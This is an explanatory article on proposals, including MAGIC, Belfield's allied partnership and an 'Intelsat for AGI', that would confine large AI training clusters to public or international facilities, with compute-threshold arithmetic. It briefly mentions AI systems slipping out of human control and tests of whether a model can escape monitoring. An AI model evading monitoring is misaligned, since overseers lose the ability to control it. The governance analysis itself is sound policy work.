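# Public or international facilities as the only permitted large AI clusters

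## What it means to allow large AI clusters only in public hands

Companies train the most capable AI models on clusters, which are groups of specialised chips linked closely enough to work as one machine. Since 2023, a number of researchers and advocacy groups have proposed limiting how many chips a private owner can hold and allowing larger clusters only in facilities run by a state, a group of allied states or an international body. Some proponents fear a future system will slip out of human control, some worry more about terrorists or hostile governments, and others about companies and countries that neglect safety because they are racing each other. No government has adopted such a rule, and as of December 2026 private companies own most of the largest clusters.

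All these plans concern compute, the processing power used to train or run AI models. A training run is the computation that produces a model. Researchers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Running the finished model for users is called inference and uses the same kind of chip. Most of the plans set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which special rules or a ban apply.

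### Why the rules attach to chips

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, compute and people who know how to combine them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why a regulator would focus on compute. A chip is a physical object that can be in only one place at a time, while anyone who has data, an algorithm or a trained model can give away a copy and still keep their own.

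Outsiders can detect large training runs, because these need thousands of chips in a building that draws a great deal of power. A seller can refuse to hand over a chip. An inspector can count chips and knows what each can do. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million, a large but countable number. Very few firms can make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia designs most AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors that go into them. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. But China has begun to produce its own AI chips, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge,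 so the supply chain is less of a single choke point than this suggests.

Specialised models, for instance in biology, can perform very well on far less compute than a general-purpose chatbot needs, so control over chips does not reach all of them. Sastry and colleagues accept that other policies would have to deal with these models. The compute needed for any given ability also falls each year, so a limit that is right today will be too loose later.

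### How a cap on clusters becomes a cap on training

Sastry and colleagues define a cluster as "any amount of compute that can be viewed as a single system", even if its parts are far apart. A law needs a more precise definition. The most exact one comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants a long halt to the development of superintelligence. Their draft treaty defines a cluster as any set of AI chips with more computing capacity, or more memory, than 16 of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip commonly used as a unit of comparison. Chips belong to one set if they share a location, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they are networked to work on a job together. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025,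 so few private individuals would exceed it by accident.

A cluster has a speed, in operations per second, and a training run has a size, in operations. Time connects them:

chips needed = size of the run ÷ (useful operations per second per chip × seconds available)

The H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in AI work. Real runs are slower because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At roughly 40 per cent of peak, one H100 does about 4×10^14 useful operations a second, or about 3.5×10^21 in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). A run of 10^24 FLOP therefore takes about 290 chips for 100 days, and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000. Doubling the time halves the number of chips needed. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3×10^24 FLOP, equivalent to about 870 H100s running for 100 days.

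The 40 per cent figure is an assumption, and changing it changes the result. Scher and colleagues assume 50 per cent and a coarser 8-bit format in which the chip runs about twice as fast. On their figures, a 16-chip cluster needs two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, compared with five on the more cautious figures above. Either way, somebody trying to break a 10^24 limit on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would need years, and better methods would overtake the work in that time. The cluster cap therefore allows the limit to be enforced by counting chips, rather than by establishing what a computation did, which is hard to do from outside.

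How well it works depends on the ratio between the two limits. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed the thresholds in eight proposals and found that four give numbers. Three of those four limit both speed and total training compute: the treaty of Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The conversions of their limits in the last two columns below treat the speeds as peak 16-bit speeds and use the 40 per cent assumption.

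| Proposal | Training banned above | Limit on cluster speed | In H100 chips | Time for the largest such cluster to reach the training ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s outside monitored sites | 16 | about 5 years |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP a second | about 10,000 | about 8 years |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP a second | about 100,000 | about 290 days |

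With the first two pairs of numbers, the cap on clusters nearly enforces the cap on training by itself. Under Aguirre's limits, an owner could finish a forbidden run in under ten months on a permitted cluster, so the scheme also depends on other measures, such as official approval before a run begins. "Large" here can mean anything from two servers to a campus. Miotti and Aguirre would also require licences for smaller clusters, starting at roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s respectively.

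Sastry and colleagues describe a way to build the cap on cluster size into the hardware. Chips would exchange data at full speed with a fixed set of authorised chips and very slowly with any others, so that nobody could combine them into a larger cluster. They present this as a research direction whose feasibility is unproven.

A cap on cluster size would restrict inference as well as training, because a company that serves a model to millions of people also wants thousands of chips in one place. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by permitting large clusters at monitored sites, where inspectors check that the chips are only running old models or doing other approved work.

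### Four questions inside "public facility"

A cap on private clusters does not by itself determine what may exist above it. Most of the proposals would allow some kind of public facility, a term that combines four things that can vary separately: who owns the cluster, who operates it, who may use it, and whether anyone else may have one.

Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, two American government laboratories, have nearly the same ownership and management, but only Los Alamos does work that is reserved for the government. The US Department of Energy owns Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, including its supercomputers. UT-Battelle, a company set up by the University of Tennessee and the research contractor Battelle, took over running it under contract in 2000. Scientists from universities and industry apply for time on the machines. Others don't need the laboratory's permission to build a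 computer of the same size, and companies have built much larger AI clusters. Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, has the same owner and a similar arrangement with contractors; the University of California ran it for its first six decades. Outsiders cannot apply to use its weapons, and American law forbids private parties to make nuclear weapons.

The same separation appears in the AI proposals. Under the treaty of Scher and colleagues, governments need not own any chips. A large data centre could keep its site and owner if it accepted inspectors. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Sastry and colleagues describe a "compute reserve", in which one or more governments would buy most or all of the newest chips at market prices, then resell them or lease out time on them, releasing more or less compute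 depending on how fast they wanted AI to advance. This is nearly the reverse of the treaty, since the owner is public and most users could be private. Sastry and colleagues also discuss chips that start a large job only after several parties have signed for it cryptographically, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. Neither the owner nor the operator could then start a dangerous run alone.

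An exclusive facility is a public or international facility that may hold a large AI cluster when the law forbids such clusters everywhere else. A non-exclusive facility operates alongside legal private clusters. Licensed private clusters are large clusters that companies own and run under a government permit with conditions.

A public or international project could reserve all advanced AI work for itself or only the riskiest part. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a January 2026 working note from a research nonprofit, criticises existing plans for an international project on this point. It argues that they pay too little attention to speeding up the kinds of AI that help, as opposed to those that carry major risks, such as superintelligent agents with wide powers in the real world. A cap on chips is a poor way to separate the two, because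 the same cluster can train either kind.

### The two meanings of "CERN for AI"

Politicians and researchers often call such a facility a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. They use the name for both exclusive and non-exclusive facilities, though CERN itself is non-exclusive. Its members pooled their money because accelerators cost too much for one university or small country, and they never asked anyone else to stop building them. The United States ran a large rival collider near Chicago for decades.

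The early literature on AI institutions kept to that sense. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, sorted the possible bodies into four models:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science, as the UN's climate panel does.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) among its models.
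- A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced AI and spread access to it, as a partnership of governments and companies.
- An AI Safety Project, the one modelled on CERN and on the fusion reactor project ITER, would give leading researchers large amounts of compute to work on making AI reliable.

None of the four institutions that Ho and colleagues propose is an exclusive facility. The Safety Project would get access to advanced models through agreements with the companies that build them, and Ho and colleagues worry that it would draw safety researchers away from those companies. Both points assume that the companies keep building advanced models. The scheme also separates two functions, with the Collaborative building frontier AI and the Governance Organization controlling inputs such as chips. An exclusive facility would have to do both, or at least have a partner body that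 controls the inputs. Ho and colleagues mention one precedent for such a facility, the Atomic Development Authority, which the United States proposed after the Second World War to take charge of dangerous nuclear work everywhere.

By 2024, "CERN for AI" referred to several kinds of institution. Sastry and colleagues distinguished a facility that would supply compute to any large research project from ones devoted to frontier models, public goods such as clean energy, or safety. They expected private companies to keep competing alongside it. But one proposal they cite for the term, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), would have a monopoly. The Future of Life Institute (2024), an advocacy group, used the term for a project that would centralise frontier training runs in one facility, with a separate agency to verify compliance. Under its proposal, only countries that committed to safe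 practices could accumulate large amounts of compute.

In Europe, a "CERN for AI" has come to mean a facility that works alongside private developers rather than replacing them. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* describes a well-funded research institution, which the think tank expects to support an ecosystem of start-ups. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, describes a CERN-like body that would manage relations with commercial laboratories. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from an Oxford group, cites both CERN and Airbus as precedents, and Airbus competes with Boeing. Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley and a vision*, proposes pooling the resources of many countries and companies in a single civilian effort, possibly spread over several sites. That is closer to a merger of the existing developers than to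 a new laboratory, but it would be exclusive only if the law barred new developers from starting up.

The two meanings, exclusive and non-exclusive, call for different arguments. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that merging all the companies during a pause would make the world safer but is politically out of reach. It also argues that the new laboratory governments might actually fund would be two or three generations behind the leaders and do little for safety. That judgement assumes that enforcement is scarcer than research. Someone who thinks safety research is the bottleneck could still want a non-exclusive laboratory, but evidence that a shared laboratory does good science does not support closing the others.

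### Five positions

Five answers to the question of who may hold a large cluster are on offer.

In the first, a single international facility would hold the world's only large cluster, and every state would ban any others. MAGIC is the best-known design of this kind.

In the second, the United States and its allies would share a facility and allow no private rivals on their own territory. Forethought has proposed an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international satellite consortium of the 1960s. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks people do. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) pairs an allied public-private partnership with an agreement that would keep the most advanced chips from countries outside it.

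In the third, each government would run its own large clusters and forbid private ones within its borders.

In the fourth, companies would go on owning and operating large clusters under licence.

Under the fifth position, nobody, including governments, could have a large AI cluster. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues comes closest. It would ban large training runs for everyone, but existing large clusters could keep operating under inspection.

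## One world facility with a ban everywhere else

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) sets out the fullest plan for a world with only one large cluster. It appeared in October 2023, a few weeks before the British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety. MAGIC's member states would forbid anyone outside the facility from developing advanced AI. Andrea Miotti, then at the London AI company Conjecture, published two companion papers that autumn. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) was addressed to the summit's delegates, and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains draft articles for states to sign.

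### Why development would move to one place

Evaluators normally test a model for dangerous abilities after a company has finished it. Hausenloy and colleagues think this is too late, because a system can improve quickly during training and a dangerous model may exist before anyone has examined it. Governments do not wait for somebody to engineer a new biological weapon before they regulate the work. Miotti adds in *Taking control* that tests miss dangerous abilities because nobody has a complete list of them or of the situations that bring them out, and people often discover what a model can do only after millions are using it. Overseers would therefore have to follow a model from the start of training and be able to stop the run.

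Inspectors could work inside several companies, so watching from the start does not require a single site. Anthropic suggested something similar in December 2026. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that the company wants independent evaluators to have access to laboratories' internal processes.

Inspectors cannot remove competition, though. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a race in which each developer wants, or claims to want, to slow down and spend more on safety, but would fall behind the others if it did. A single project has no rivals, so it can pause for as long as it needs to. This is the best argument for MAGIC, but it depends entirely on the ban, because without it MAGIC would be another developer in the race, and probably slower than the others.

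OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since proposed a way to ease the race while leaving the companies in place, which Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, recounts in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Each laboratory would adopt common limits and cross none of them until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. That might work if everybody complied, but each company's own promise gives the others little assurance. If only one site is permitted, any other large cluster is a breach. The American plan of 1946 for atomic energy used the same reasoning.

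### How the ban would work

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest two thresholds for the total FLOP used in a training run. Above the lower "Frontier Threshold", for which they give no figure, a run could go ahead under national supervision, with closer monitoring, reporting and regular audits. Above the upper "Horizon Threshold", which they propose setting at 10^24 FLOP, states would prohibit runs everywhere except at MAGIC.

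Miotti's treaty sets the lower threshold at 10^21 FLOP. A single H100 can do that much computation in about a month, so a university department could cross the threshold. Under *Taking control*, a developer between the two thresholds would have to convince a regulator certified by MAGIC, with positive evidence, that its model keeps the risk of extinction acceptably low. Miotti concedes that nobody yet knows how to produce such evidence. Until somebody does, a strict regulator would have to refuse everything above 10^21 FLOP.

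The first enforcers would be cloud-computing companies, which rent out processing power and would be ordered by member states to block any run above the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues expect this to need no new monitoring within each country, because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' jobs and almost all AI developers work with one. That holds for a start-up that rents its chips, but not for Google or Meta, which train models in their own data centres and would have to block their own runs.

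In the longer term, members would track chips through a "chip directory". The plan also adds export controls on advanced chips, their designs and the machines that make them, which would apply to states outside the treaty and to members that broke it. In 2023 almost any company could buy H100s, and nobody kept a register of where they went. Hausenloy and colleagues quote an estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than a hundred organisations, and probably about thirty, could gather enough chips for a state-of-the-art model. But far more than thirty could break a limit of 10^24, because the chips to finish such a run in 100 days cost roughly $9 million at 2025 prices.

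The export controls would also give states a reason to join, and members would share in what the facility produced. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first results to be scientific, like those of AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Sharing a discovery with one more country costs almost nothing. Profits from general-purpose systems would come later, and the plan has no formula for dividing them. States without an AI company would gain a say they now lack. The United States would give up its lead, and the plan offers it little in return beyond greater safety.

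*Taking control* adds an emergency system, which Miotti calls a kill switch. Regulators would watch for signs of danger, raise an alarm, and order developers or cloud companies to halt a training run or withdraw a model. They would rehearse this every few months, and one suggested drill would take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

The MAGIC plan by Hausenloy and colleagues would ban training above the limit. Miotti's draft treaty would also oblige states to prohibit the possession and use of any system above it, which would have outlawed GPT-4, a model already on sale. The treaty contains no express exception for an international body, although its signatories promise to negotiate the creation of a body that would research powerful systems. The treaty also defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Developers now train mostly in 16-bit and 8-bit formats, so on a literal reading most modern runs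 would count as far smaller than they are.

### The work inside

MAGIC's scientists would first try to match the best existing models, which in 2023 meant GPT-4, with designs they could prove safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly make the models more capable. If they failed, they would stop and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

Hausenloy and colleagues give two examples of such designs. "Cognitive emulation" imitates human reasoning so that people can predict a system's limits. The "Open Agency" model separates a system's picture of the world from the part that plans and acts. Neither can compete with an ordinary model with more compute, so in an open market the less safe product would win. Hausenloy and colleagues compare this to petrol. Unleaded fuel was the weaker product, but it improved and overtook leaded fuel after governments restricted leaded fuel. A ban on outside development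 would protect safer AI in the same way while it matured.

The comparison is imperfect because drivers could already buy unleaded petrol when governments acted, whereas nobody has built a provably safe general-purpose model. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that they have little empirical evidence for the safer designs. If nobody ever proves a model safe, MAGIC amounts to a permanent ban plus a research institute. If its managers accept less than proof, everyone depends on their judgement, and they have an interest in approving the next model because their institute grows when they do. Miotti's treaty would have a single agency do the research, adjust the thresholds and decide whether to lift the ban. Critics who want no large clusters at all say that any such exception defeats the cap.

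Safety research could also help people build more dangerous AI. If MAGIC found a way to get GPT-4's abilities out of a much smaller model, anyone who applied the same method to the largest models would get something far more powerful. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore have MAGIC vet its results before sharing them, even with researchers from member states. New medicines could still reach every member, but the safety methods that outside developers most needed might stay inside MAGIC.

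The facility's scientists would work in separate compartments on machines with no internet connection. They would accept background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and could go to prison for disclosing secrets. After leaving, they could not work on similar projects elsewhere. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral host country such as Singapore, and cite the Manhattan Project as proof that a large organisation can keep a secret.

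### The admitted limits and the fallback

Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a single closed organisation would probably make slower progress on safety than many groups trying different approaches. They also see no need to move every researcher to one place, because people can use a cluster remotely. Their fallback is a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. They say this network would involve further trade-offs in security and control.

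This version has several sites instead of one but keeps the ban on large AI clusters elsewhere, so most of the argument about racing still applies. Some rivalry might return, because a government could come to see the laboratory on its soil as its own. Having more sites also gives thieves more places to copy model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Wide membership also conflicts with security. The ban works better the more states join, but each additional nationality inside the facility gives spies another way in. Hausenloy and colleagues would open the moratorium to all states but limit the most advanced research to a few people, chosen for their expertise and screened for security risks and conflicts of interest, with as much international balance as possible. They believe states would still join for the economic benefits and added safety. A government that had closed its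 own AI companies might want more than that, such as a place for its own scientists in the advanced research.

They do not discuss political feasibility or the laws needed to enforce the ban. They suggest only that the United States and a few other countries start by imposing national moratoria and later turn them into a treaty. *Taking control* proposed dates for a similar sequence. States would receive the draft treaty at a second summit six months after the first, and most of the major AI powers would sign within a year. A second summit took place in Seoul in May 2024, but governments did not take up the treaty there or afterwards.

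### The 10^24 limit against today's models

Miotti recommended a threshold of 10^24 FLOP in 2023, describing it as roughly the size of ChatGPT and far more than most AI development needed. The leading models had already passed it. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2×10^25 FLOP to train by outside estimates. The chip counts below assume that an H100 runs at 40 per cent of its peak.

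| Training run | FLOP | Multiple of MAGIC's limit | H100 chips for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run allowed outside MAGIC | 10^24 | 1 | about 290 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3×10^24 | 3 | about 870 |
| GPT-4 | 2×10^25 | 20 | about 5,800 |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | under 10^26 | up to 100 | up to 29,000 |

The figure for Claude comes from Kaplan's December 2026 post. According to Radar Digital, it covers some models that set new performance records. If states adopted the limit now, no private developer could train a new model of that size. In 2023 the limit would have affected a handful of companies, but by 2026 it would also affect firms well behind the leaders.

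The limit also allows more capable models now than it did in 2023. A common estimate is that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. If that is right, the compute needed has fallen by a factor of 27 in the three years since October 2023. A run of 10^24 FLOP would now achieve about what 2.7×10^25 achieved then, which is roughly GPT-4's level. To hold outsiders to the original level of ability, MAGIC would have had to lower its limit to about 4×10^22. Eleven H100s can do that much computation in 100 days, and Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored.

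Hausenloy and colleagues expected algorithms to improve, so they proposed lowering the threshold over time. Miotti's treaty provides for a review in Geneva at least once a year. But each cut extends the ban to smaller clusters and more owners, which makes it harder to enforce.

Recent statements from Anthropic suggest that the problem is getting worse. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms, and that progress may speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs do not grow much. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he also warned that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss some strong models. Since June the company has recommended 10^25. That threshold would determine which developers are regulated, and it is still ten times the level at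 which MAGIC would ban training.

A FLOP total also reveals little about how a developer used the compute. Kaplan compared three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, that were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. Radar Digital reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of abilities. The difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good answers. An outsider could undermine MAGIC by taking a published model such as DeepSeek-V3 and adding reinforcement learning that used less than 10^24 FLOP. Hausenloy and colleagues define the threshold by a model's training run and do not say whether the compute already used to train a borrowed model counts.

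How much this matters depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the Anthropic figure very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, because small, unmonitored clusters could soon be dangerous. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, was less alarmed. Nesov tentatively guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3×10^26 FLOP and that newer methods are about three times as efficient, so an equally strong model would still need about 10^26, a hundred times MAGIC's limit of 10^24. If efficiency tripled each year, such a model could be trained within the limit in a little over four years. If it grew tenfold each year, that would take two. The estimate comes from an outsider, but it suggests that MAGIC's limit would keep private developers below today's best models for a few years. The ban in Miotti's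 later plan, *A Narrow Path*, starts at 10^27, and most of the 2026 Claude models would fall below that by a factor of ten.

Kaplan would rely less on any single measure. His company proposes combining tests of a finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can escape monitoring, and an assessment of how much AI contributes to building new systems. MAGIC could add such tests, but its case rests on the claim that testing a finished model comes too late. A compute limit has the advantage over these tests that a regulator can apply it before the training run begins.

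### Belfield's separate inspectors

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposed dividing MAGIC's functions between two institutions, a "CERN for AI" and a verification agency. The Future of Life Institute published the proposal in July 2024, when it recommended a $15,000 grant for the work. The agency's leverage would come from restrictions on chip imports by any country that had not signed a verifiable commitment to safe practices.

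This arrangement deals with the conflict of interest in Miotti's treaty, because the people who build the models would not also police the limit. It is looser than MAGIC in that a country in good standing could own a great deal of compute, presumably to run models and to train smaller ones. The facility would also share its frontier models with outsiders under the agency's supervision, whereas MAGIC would begin by releasing scientific discoveries. It matters whether outsiders would receive the model weights or only remote access, because the agency could not take the weights back.

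The agency could also operate without the facility by inspecting clusters that companies or governments owned. Belfield (2025) later kept the agency but replaced the world facility with the allied partnership.

### A facility that its members can switch off

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* warns that a successful global project could become powerful relative to any single member state. A 2026 proposal for "multi-sovereign" deterrence builds on MAGIC and tries to solve this problem by letting member states halt the project themselves. An International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most frontier compute into a few monitored sites, starting with the largest existing training centres and merging them over time. MAGIC's ban concerns training, but this organisation would also control much of the inference compute, so it could see what people used the models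 for. AI research above a compute threshold would be allowed only under its supervision, and the threshold would fall as algorithms improved.

The facility's governance would be modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries set up in the early 1950s to run their coal and steel industries jointly. A strong executive would make decisions quickly, member governments could constrain it, and a parliament could dismiss it. The organisation itself could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as developing safe systems and building defences against misuse.

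A large enough minority of member states could vote to impose a pause against the organisation's wishes. A similar minority, perhaps 30 per cent, could trigger remote off-switches on the chips. As a final safeguard, the sites would be in remote areas so that a state which believed the organisation had fallen into the wrong hands could bomb them without killing many people.

The off-switch would give small countries influence and prevent a majority from protecting a dangerous project. But it would also let a third of the members stop advanced AI for everyone, and they could use that power to extract concessions on unrelated matters. The military safeguard would distribute power far less equally, since only a few states could carry out such a strike. Both features would also weaken security, because the sites would have to be left vulnerable on purpose, even though MAGIC was supposed to be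 one of the best-protected places on Earth. An enemy could also gain control of the off-switch and use it.

The proposal also addresses the politics, which Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside. France, Britain and other European states would form an early coalition and press the United States and China to join. They would announce in advance that they might respond to unilateral AI development with market restrictions, then cyberattacks and sabotage, and as a last resort missile strikes on data centres. The author argues that agreement could come quickly, because the European Coal and Steel Community went from announcement to working institutions in a little over two years. However, its members were six neighbours, and none of them had to give up a lead in the most important technology of the day. The threats could also start the kind of war the organisation is meant to prevent, and the author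 is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm. If no global regime exists by the time AI automates much of AI research, the author's second choice is a US-led alliance of democracies that would pool its compute and talent and pause at that point.

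## A facility shared by the United States and its allies

A group of allies could set up a joint facility without waiting for a world treaty. Haydn Belfield's proposal for an allied public-private partnership, written in 2024 and published in July 2025, would join the United States, friendly governments and the leading AI companies in one project. The philosopher William MacAskill describes a more formal body, "Intelsat for AGI", in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It would be a treaty organisation whose members hold shares and vote. Belfield would exclude China, while MacAskill would let it join without a founder's rights. Both want the riskiest training to end up in one place, but neither proposes as strict a ban as MAGIC's.

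### Belfield's partnership

CERN, the fusion reactor ITER and the International Space Station all brought rival states together. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that those projects were mainly scientific, whereas frontier AI has important military uses and rivals would try hard to steal it. He concludes that a joint American and Chinese project is neither feasible nor desirable. The members of the project he proposes would be liberal democracies in Europe, East Asia and the Commonwealth, including Taiwan. Companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic would be partners.

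He takes the structure from the F-35 fighter programme, which became notorious for running over budget and behind schedule. Lockheed Martin leads the work, subcontractors in the partner countries do parts of it, and the partner governments share the cost. The partner countries fall into three tiers, which reflect how much each paid, how much technology it receives, which subcontracts its companies can bid for and how early it gets the aircraft. In the AI version, the United States would get the most access and the largest benefits.

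Allies would probably have no vote. Belfield expects Washington to refuse unanimity, one vote per country, and votes weighted by contribution (as at the International Monetary Fund), because each risks deadlock or the United States being outvoted. The US government would make the decisions after notifying or consulting the others. Allies could negotiate terms before joining, object later, and leave. Leaving would be a weak threat once they had paid for the clusters, since the clusters would be in the United States, under American guard. But the Netherlands or Taiwan could still withhold chipmaking machines or chips for the next cluster, so their influence would last as long as the project needed to keep buying them.

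The plan has five phases:

1. Governments agree on funding, partners and a site. They promise to buy the next generation of AI chips, because companies will already have ordered the current one.
2. The partnership builds a pilot cluster and trains a frontier model on it, with risk assessments and tests before, during and after the run.
3. If the pilot succeeds, members pay for a larger cluster with newer chips. They decide afresh before each further step, about every one to two years.
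4. The remaining private and national projects fold into the partnership. Chipmakers sell it their newest chips first, and perhaps eventually sell them to nobody else for a set period.
5. The partnership makes agreements with adversaries. It might share evidence about its training runs or admit inspectors, but rival states would not become members.

Users in member countries would reach the models remotely, or licensed organisations there would receive the weights and serve their own markets. Belfield compares the second option to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships reactor fuel to power stations under inspection.

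The partnership would be non-exclusive through its first three phases. Even in the fourth, Belfield says, governments would not be "banning" private training. The main American law he mentions, the Defense Production Act, obliges companies to fill government orders first, which suits priority buying better than closing a laboratory. A company could keep the chips it had and buy the partnership's old ones later. If the newest chip were three times as fast as the last, the company would need roughly three times as many old chips to match a given cluster, along with more power and space, but a rich company could do it.

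Belfield assumes that progress will keep depending mainly on compute, and he accepts that large algorithmic improvements would make his proposals much less compelling. Anthropic has recently credited better algorithms with much of the latest gain in ability, which suggests that a developer confined to older chips would fall behind more slowly than Belfield expected.

### Ranking the three kinds of project

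Belfield ranks his partnership, private projects and national projects on seven properties, from 1 (best) to 3 (worst). "Legitimacy" covers both wide acceptance and broad sharing of benefits. "Misuse" means a developer using AI to violate people's rights, for instance by weakening democracy. The totals in the bottom row are not Belfield's.

| Property | Allied project | National project | Private projects |
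|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Security against theft | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Legitimacy | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Safety | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Freedom from harmful racing | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Low risk of conflict | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Low risk of misuse | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Sum | 10 | 16 | 16 |

The allied project wins easily if every property counts the same. But the ranks are Belfield's judgements, and he offers them as a contribution to a debate he does not claim to settle. The result also depends on how much weight a reader gives to feasibility, where the allied project comes last. Let feasibility have weight *w* and each other property a weight of 1. The totals are then:

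- private: 15 + *w*
- national: 14 + 2*w*
- allied: 7 + 3*w*

The allied project stays ahead until *w* reaches 4, where it ties with private development at 19. Above that, private development scores higher. A national project overtakes the allied one if security against theft counts more than seven times as much as anything else.

The racing and conflict rows overlap, and each of the three projects has the same rank in both. If the two rows count as one property, the allied project's lead shrinks, and private development catches up when feasibility has a weight of 3.5.

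Feasibility differs from the other criteria because a project's merits matter only if somebody builds it. A campaign for an allied project might persuade Washington to centralise AI but not to share it with allies. That would produce a national project, which Belfield ranks last on racing, conflict and misuse.

I find one assumption behind the allied column harder to accept than any of the weights.

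The partnership ranks first on legitimacy and preventing misuse largely because several democratic governments would oversee it. But under Belfield's design only the United States would make the decisions, which weakens the case for that ranking. He replies that the United States would have to keep most of its partners more or less satisfied or lose them. This would constrain it, but less than giving the partners a vote would.

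### The original Intelsat

MacAskill would give allies votes, under rules taken from the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat. He and Rose Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In 1962 Congress created a company, COMSAT, to build a global satellite system with other countries. The US government wanted a quick success in the space race and a service that would carry American influence to poorer countries. The likely alternative was a monopoly owned by the telephone company AT&T, which would mostly have linked rich countries.

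The United States had the money and technology to build a satellite system alone, and European governments knew that they could not build a rival. In August 1964 they signed an interim agreement with Canada, Japan and Australia. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. Members put in capital, earned a return on it and voted according to their expected use.

The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. But fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 per cent from other members, so some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, the requirement dropped to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them for ever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

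Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent by 1969. It kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade, partly because a 1965 American rule prohibited launching rival communications satellites from the United States, and no other member could put such a satellite into orbit by itself at the time. Its permanent agreement of 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent and let members set up separate systems. Europe had its own launcher, Ariane, by 1979. Ronald Reagan allowed American competitors in 1984, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

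MacAskill and Hadshar accept that AGI differs from satellites in important ways. Armed forces ran their own classified satellites, so Intelsat's members could share a civilian network without sharing military secrets. A single AGI model might both design medicines and plan cyberattacks, so the United States would be more reluctant to give other countries access to it. Government agencies had also developed much of the satellite technology, whereas companies build today's AI and own almost all the chips.

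The United States also depends more on its allies now, especially for TSMC's chips and ASML's machines. MacAskill and Hadshar think this makes a deal more valuable to Washington but slower to negotiate, because Europe settled quickly in 1964 partly for lack of an alternative. The larger rewards from AGI could help the negotiations, since even a small share might be worth a great deal.

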